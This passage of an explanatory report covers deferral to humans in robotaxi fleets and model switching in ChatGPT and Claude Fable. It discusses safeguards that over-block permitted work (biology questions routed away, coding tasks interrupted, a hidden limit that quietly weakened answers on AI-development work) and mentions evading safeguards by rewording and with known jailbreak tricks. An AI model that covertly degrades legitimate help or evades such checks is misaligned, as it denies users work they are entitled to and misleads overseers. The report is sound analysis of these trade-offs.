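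The real queue may have been worse than this one, since only agents certified for a type of request can answer it. Answering requests in order can also waste effort. Smith, a law professor, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

### Putting the queue into the decision

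Chow's rule compares the risk of an error with a fixed cost of referral. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) lets that cost rise with the number of cases already waiting. In its model, an LLM outputs an answer and a confidence level for a question. The system either returns the answer or adds the question to an expert's queue. A wrong answer costs *c*_e, an expert review costs *c*_exp, and every question in the queue costs *c*_hold per turn.

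If the LLM's answer has probability *h* of being right and *b* questions are already waiting, the system should defer when

*c*_e × (1 − *h*) > *M*(*b*), which rearranges to *h* < 1 − *M*(*b*)/*c*_e.

*M*(*b*) is the full cost of deferring. It includes the expert's review and the extra waiting that one more question causes, both for itself and for questions that arrive later. This is easiest to calculate on the last turn, when no more questions will come. If the expert finishes one question per turn with probability μ,

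*M*(*b*) = *c*_exp + *c*_hold × [(*b* + 1)/μ − 1].

The experiments used *c*_e = 1, *c*_exp = 0.25, *c*_hold = 0.03 and μ = 0.35, and the queue could hold eight questions. These values give the following thresholds on the last turn.

| Questions already waiting | Cost of deferring | Defer if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |
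| 8 (full) | cannot defer | never |

If there were no penalty for waiting, the threshold would be 75% for any queue length. Earlier in a run, the thresholds are lower than those in the table because deferring a question also delays later ones.

The system has to learn how reliable each confidence level is. It gets feedback only on the questions it defers, like the cascades and deferral systems that adjust during use, so a few lucky results could make an unreliable level look reliable permanently. Saketos and colleagues therefore use an estimate of each level's reliability near the bottom of the plausible range, which makes the system defer more until it has enough evidence.

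The researchers tested the method with small Qwen models on GSM8K, a second set of mathematics problems and the medical questions of MedMCQA. They measured confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. This was a poor signal on the medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68% even when all 20 answers agreed. The researchers scored each method by its regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who already knew how reliable each confidence level was. On the medical questions, a rule that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. The same rule was competitive on mathematics, where agreement was more informative.

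Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when the expert was slow. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when the expert answered every question before the next one arrived.

The experiments did not include anything like a blackout. Questions arrived independently and in the same mix throughout, and the simulated expert was always right. The basic rule would still help a fleet in a blackout, because cars that were fairly sure about a dark junction would stop asking for help and leave the agents free for the doubtful cases. But when the queue is full, the system returns the LLM's answer however doubtful it is, and a car that did the same could drive into a junction it had misread.

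### When nobody answers

A car can also get out of the way and stop in a stable state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. If nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck is meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. According to Waymo, however, the problem during the blackout was slow answers, and some cars waited at the junctions.

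Smith argues that this kind of stop should not count as a safe default. Under the standard industry scale, a level 4 vehicle handles its own failures within a limited area, while a level 3 vehicle relies on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not.

Stopping appeals to designers because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can still cause harm, depending on where the car stops and how many others do the same. One car waiting for a minute at a quiet junction barely delays other drivers. The car that delayed the ambulance put someone at risk, even though it may have been just as unlikely to cause a crash. The city also worries that stopped cars could block evacuation routes in an earthquake.

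One improvement would be a time limit on requests for help. After 30 seconds without an answer, for example, a car could cross the junction if the way is clearly free, and otherwise pull over to the kerb. Pulling over can fail if there is no space, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that companies assume a car can get off the road without human guidance.

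Reducing the number of cars before the queue builds is probably safer than relying on any default. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after its surge began. Reports to the city peaked after that because suspending rides did not immediately clear the cars from the streets.

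### When the human gives the wrong answer

A quick answer can also make things worse. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required traffic to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next.

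The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was, so asking for help led it to make a mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the agent answered "No". The car could reject advice, but that did not prevent the mistake. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but when it asks a question because it is unsure, it may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

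In his report, Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection showed them an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the problem. Nobody has yet published evidence about the connection.

Before the incident, Waymo had updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses. It says it completed the update on 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The regulator says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The regulator will examine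 whether the update was adequate and has not reached a finding.

### What companies disclose

Markey's investigation covered seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Aurora. The companies refused to say how often their agents intervene. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence rather than a US one. Average transmission delays between cars and agents ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey questions this because of the school-bus incident.

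The companies say that agents advise and the car remains responsible for driving safely. Tesla is a partial exception, because its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret and argues that the raw number would not be very informative, because its cars resolve most requests themselves.

Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests. A city planning for emergencies would learn more from how many requests leave a car stopped and how long the longest waits are. The Senate report's findings do not cover these measures either. They focus on transmission delay, but Waymo's 250-millisecond delay from the Philippines is trivial compared with waiting several minutes for a free agent.

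Waymo has released some figures under pressure. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company cited trade secrets in January 2026 when state officials asked how many cars had stalled. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing it declined to give the ratio of agents to cars, although its February figures imply about 43 cars per agent on duty.

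San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to make companies test them in joint exercises. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley and a coauthor had recommended simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for federal legislation on where agents work, what qualifications they need, how long transmission may take and what companies must report.

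A storm disrupted Waymo's service again on 18 November 2026. This time Waymo tracked the weather and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

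## Model switching in ChatGPT and Claude

Chatbot companies pass difficult messages to another model instead of a person, which avoids the kind of queue that left Waymo's cars standing in the road. OpenAI built two such switches into ChatGPT, one for hard questions and one for emotional conversations. Anthropic built one into Claude because its strongest models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon.

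### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models under one name. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) lists a main model, a "thinking" model that reasons before it answers, and smaller versions of both. A router chose between them, replacing a menu that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess".

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the router based its choice on the type of conversation, how complex the question was, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct.

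Some of these records are better evidence of competence than others. A user who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to switch models, and may prefer that answer to a right one. Only measured correctness catches such mistakes, but correctness is hard to measure for most of what people ask a chatbot. Unlike a cascade, the router also could not check the fast model's attempt.

Users complained within days. Some missed GPT-4o, the previous main model, and others found the answers worse or disliked having less control. The technology news site The Decoder reported that some suspected OpenAI of sending expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI fixed faults in the routing, brought GPT-4o back for paying users, raised the limits on reasoning and let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

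Outsiders could not easily tell whether a bad answer came from the routing decision or from the model itself. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the system might send parts of one query to different models and produce contradictions when it combined the results, but You could not confirm this.

### The December 2025 rollback

The router got more people to use reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman reported that use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI nevertheless stopped automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. In a release note quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said the change would "maximize choice". These users now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the thinking model.

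The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives another explanation. It cites a WIRED report in which a source said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard experience, and it kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers.

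Altman's figures show how much the router escalated, but not how many of those questions the fast model would have got wrong or how many the reasoning model then got right. A rise from 1% to 7% could mean that the router found many questions that users didn't know were hard, or that it made people wait for answers that would have been just as good without the extra reasoning. The drop in daily users doesn't show which is true, because people may leave over a long wait even when the answer is better.

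Returning the choice to users also has drawbacks. Users know better than a router how much an answer matters and how long they are willing to wait, but they often can't tell which questions the fast model will get wrong. When users had this choice before, under 1% of free users' activity involved reasoning models.

### Routing emotional conversations

OpenAI announced the second switch on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. When the system detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and had been harder to manipulate. This is a claim about competence, but the subject of the conversation triggers the switch, rather than a confidence signal or a density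 score.

By the end of the month, the trigger was broader. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said that the system might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It decided whether to switch for each message, and each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Most of the anger arose because ChatGPT did not announce the switch, which critics found patronising. The Decoder describes one user's tests, in which ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about its own persona or awareness, to a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Other users got similar results. The tests show that false alarms happened, but not how common they were in ordinary use, because people looking for false alarms choose messages likely to cause them.

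When a false alarm triggered a switch, the user lost the model they had picked and, often, the tone they had picked it for. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o noticed this most. The answer was not necessarily worse, since the second model could be more capable than the first.

The December rollback removed this switch for free and Go users as well. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks, so the default model could handle these conversations itself. If that is right, removing the switch was reasonable, though a benchmark average can improve even if the reasoning model would still have helped in some kinds of conversation.

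### Tracking risk over a whole conversation

A message that looks ordinary can mean something else after an hour of despairing ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes made in May 2026 to address this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when answering later requests. A separate model also writes "safety summaries", short notes about serious warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and restricts this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

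ChatGPT now responds to a warning sign by changing its answer, for example to calm the conversation or leave out dangerous details. OpenAI presents this as a change in how ChatGPT responds and does not mention handing the message to another model.

In long test conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often responses are still unsafe. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%.

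OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse and found no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but most ordinary chats would never involve a summary, so a problem in the few that did might not show up in the average.

### Who chooses the model now

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a simpler menu for Plus and Pro users, with levels from Instant upwards, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Users could choose whether to let Instant switch to the next level when a question needed more reasoning. In August, OpenAI added a slider for how much thought goes into an answer and gave free users a "Think" button for harder questions.

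By late October, automatic switching had shrunk further. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the setting was no longer available to Plus and Pro users on the web, though Business customers could still let ChatGPT add reasoning automatically while Instant was selected. The guide's other automatic switches depend on usage, not on whether the second model can handle the question. For example, a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves to GPT-5.6 at its medium level.

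The guide does not mention routing emotional conversations, so it is unclear whether any paid plan still has that switch.

### Why Claude Fable hands requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate classifiers that check each request for signs of misuse. If they flag a request, a less capable model answers it. At launch, that model was always Claude Opus 4.8, and the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output.

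These switches use the same architecture as a competence router, but they exist because the stronger model could do harm, not because its competence is in doubt. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 could give an attacker help that no other source could. In one test, models of Fable's class beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic cited that success as a reason for caution, whereas a competence router would have kept such questions with Fable.

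Anthropic's newer Opus models follow the same logic. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back, but Opus 5.5, which is better at biology, passes questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* attributes this fallback to Opus 5.5's greater capability, which means the questions go to Opus 5 because it is worse at answering them.

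Who is asking also matters, because organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards. The checks are relevant to how likely someone is to misuse an answer, but not to how likely the model is to get it right.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", and Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier launch.

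A version of Chow's rule shows why a company might want one. Suppose answering a dangerous request costs *M*, blocking a harmless one costs *f*, and a request has probability *p* of being dangerous. Answering costs *p* × *M* on average, and blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *f*, if the weaker model's answer is of no use to an attacker. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *f*, which rearranges to *p* > *f* / (*M* + *f*).

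If missing a dangerous request is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. It would then block requests with a 0.1% chance, even though 999 out of 1,000 of them are harmless. The 10,000 figure is invented, but any similar ratio makes most blocked requests false alarms, even when the classifier estimates the chance of danger accurately.

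Falling back to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to justify. A harmless question sent to Opus still gets an answer, so *f* is lower than it would be for a refusal, which lowers the threshold for blocking.

### How often Fable switches

Anthropic estimated at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch, counting both correct flags and false alarms. The switches fell mostly on particular groups. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist would have encountered the safeguard far more often than a novelist.

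In August, Anthropic rewrote its rules for which biology requests its classifier should flag, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually stay with Fable, while those on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

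Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no miss rate. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 test requests, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one flags 150. Flags fall by 85% whether those 150 include all 20 dangerous requests or only 10.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had a new cybersecurity classifier designed to block a technique for getting round the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can compare this increase with the later improvement in biology.

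Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also repeats the 85% figure for biology, which probably refers to the August change rather than a second cut. The founder of one routing company told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

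Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, keeps the same design. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most Claude applications, requests flagged for cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5.

### What the user sees

Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a web page the user never saw can trigger a switch even when the question is harmless. The user gets a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. The flagged request is still in the conversation at that point, so it may trigger another switch. ChatGPT's emotional routing, by contrast, chose a model separately for each message.

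Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who build on Claude must enable it themselves if they want it. Until they do, their software receives a code indicating that the model stopped when a request is flagged, instead of an answer from a second model.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that took effect without notifying the user. When a request concerned the development of advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately limited its effectiveness. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing this safeguard from Anthropic's 319-page safety document.

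Anthropic expected the hidden limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes strong objections from researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limit "appalling". Within days Anthropic apologised and announced that the affected requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which is the best argument either company has made for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

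That may well be true, but each hidden false alarm does more damage than a visible one. Someone who sees a notice can reword the request, report the mistake or use another product, while someone who gets a weakened answer without a notice may trust it or conclude that the problem is harder than it is. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so a low count is weaker evidence that a hidden safeguard is accurate.

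### Comparing the switches

| | GPT-5 router | ChatGPT's emotional routing | Claude Fable's fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a switch | A question that seems to need reasoning | Distress, later any sensitive or emotional topic | Signs of possible misuse in certain fields |
| Purpose | A better answer | A more careful answer | Less help for attackers |
| Second model | Stronger and slower | Often a reasoning model; stricter | Weaker |
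| Is the user told? | The wait is noticeable | Only on asking | Yes, by a notice and a label |
| Cost of a false alarm | Waiting time and computation | Losing the chosen model and its tone | A weaker answer, or none in some software |
| Cost of a missed case | A worse answer | A badly handled crisis | Help with serious harm |

A user can often get past a false alarm from Fable by rewording the request, but the false alarm may still cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, and it charges separately for the answer from Opus. Anthropic says that charging for these requests makes coordinated attacks on the safeguards harder, and that false alarms are rarest in the categories it charges for.

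### Measuring missed cases and answer quality

Most of the published figures are about how often a switch happens. OpenAI reported the rise in reasoning use, and Anthropic reported the share of sessions with a switch and the later reduction. Companies can get these numbers from their logs. To judge the routing, they would also have to know what happened to the messages that weren't switched, and whether the second model's answers were good enough.

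Missed cases differ between the three switches. For the GPT-5 router, a missed case is a fast-model error that the reasoning model would have avoided. A company could look for these errors by running both models on a random sample of the questions left to the fast model, which is simple when someone can check the answers. Missed distress or misuse is rarer and harder to find. If one unflagged message in 10,000 were a missed case, reviewers would have to read about a million to find 100. They could save effort by reading more of the messages that scored close to the threshold, but would then overlook missed cases that the classifier scored very low.

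Anthropic has published some evidence on misses in cybersecurity. An outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests, with or without 30 publicly known tricks for evading safeguards. This is a good result on familiar attacks but weaker evidence about new ones, since the guard models in MOOD did far worse on unfamiliar failures.

The best figure on answer quality comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out through typed commands. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic used it to test Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Each interrupted task can reduce the number of successes by at most one, so unless chance widened the gap, the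 safeguards interrupted at least 5% of the tasks. If Fable or Opus still completed some of those, the share was higher.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 with the safeguards scored 74.6% on a related set of scientific tasks, while Mythos scored 75.3%. The smaller gap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the safeguards have improved, because the tasks are different.

Benchmark tasks also differ from what people ask. A more direct test would have both Fable and Opus answer harmless requests that the classifier flagged, then ask raters to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Anthropic keeps conversations with these models for 30 days by default, partly to find false alarms, so it probably has the requests it would need. OpenAI could do the same for emotional conversations, with clinicians as the raters. It based its statement that reasoning models follow guidelines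 more consistently on general tests, and it has not published a comparison on the messages that ChatGPT switched.
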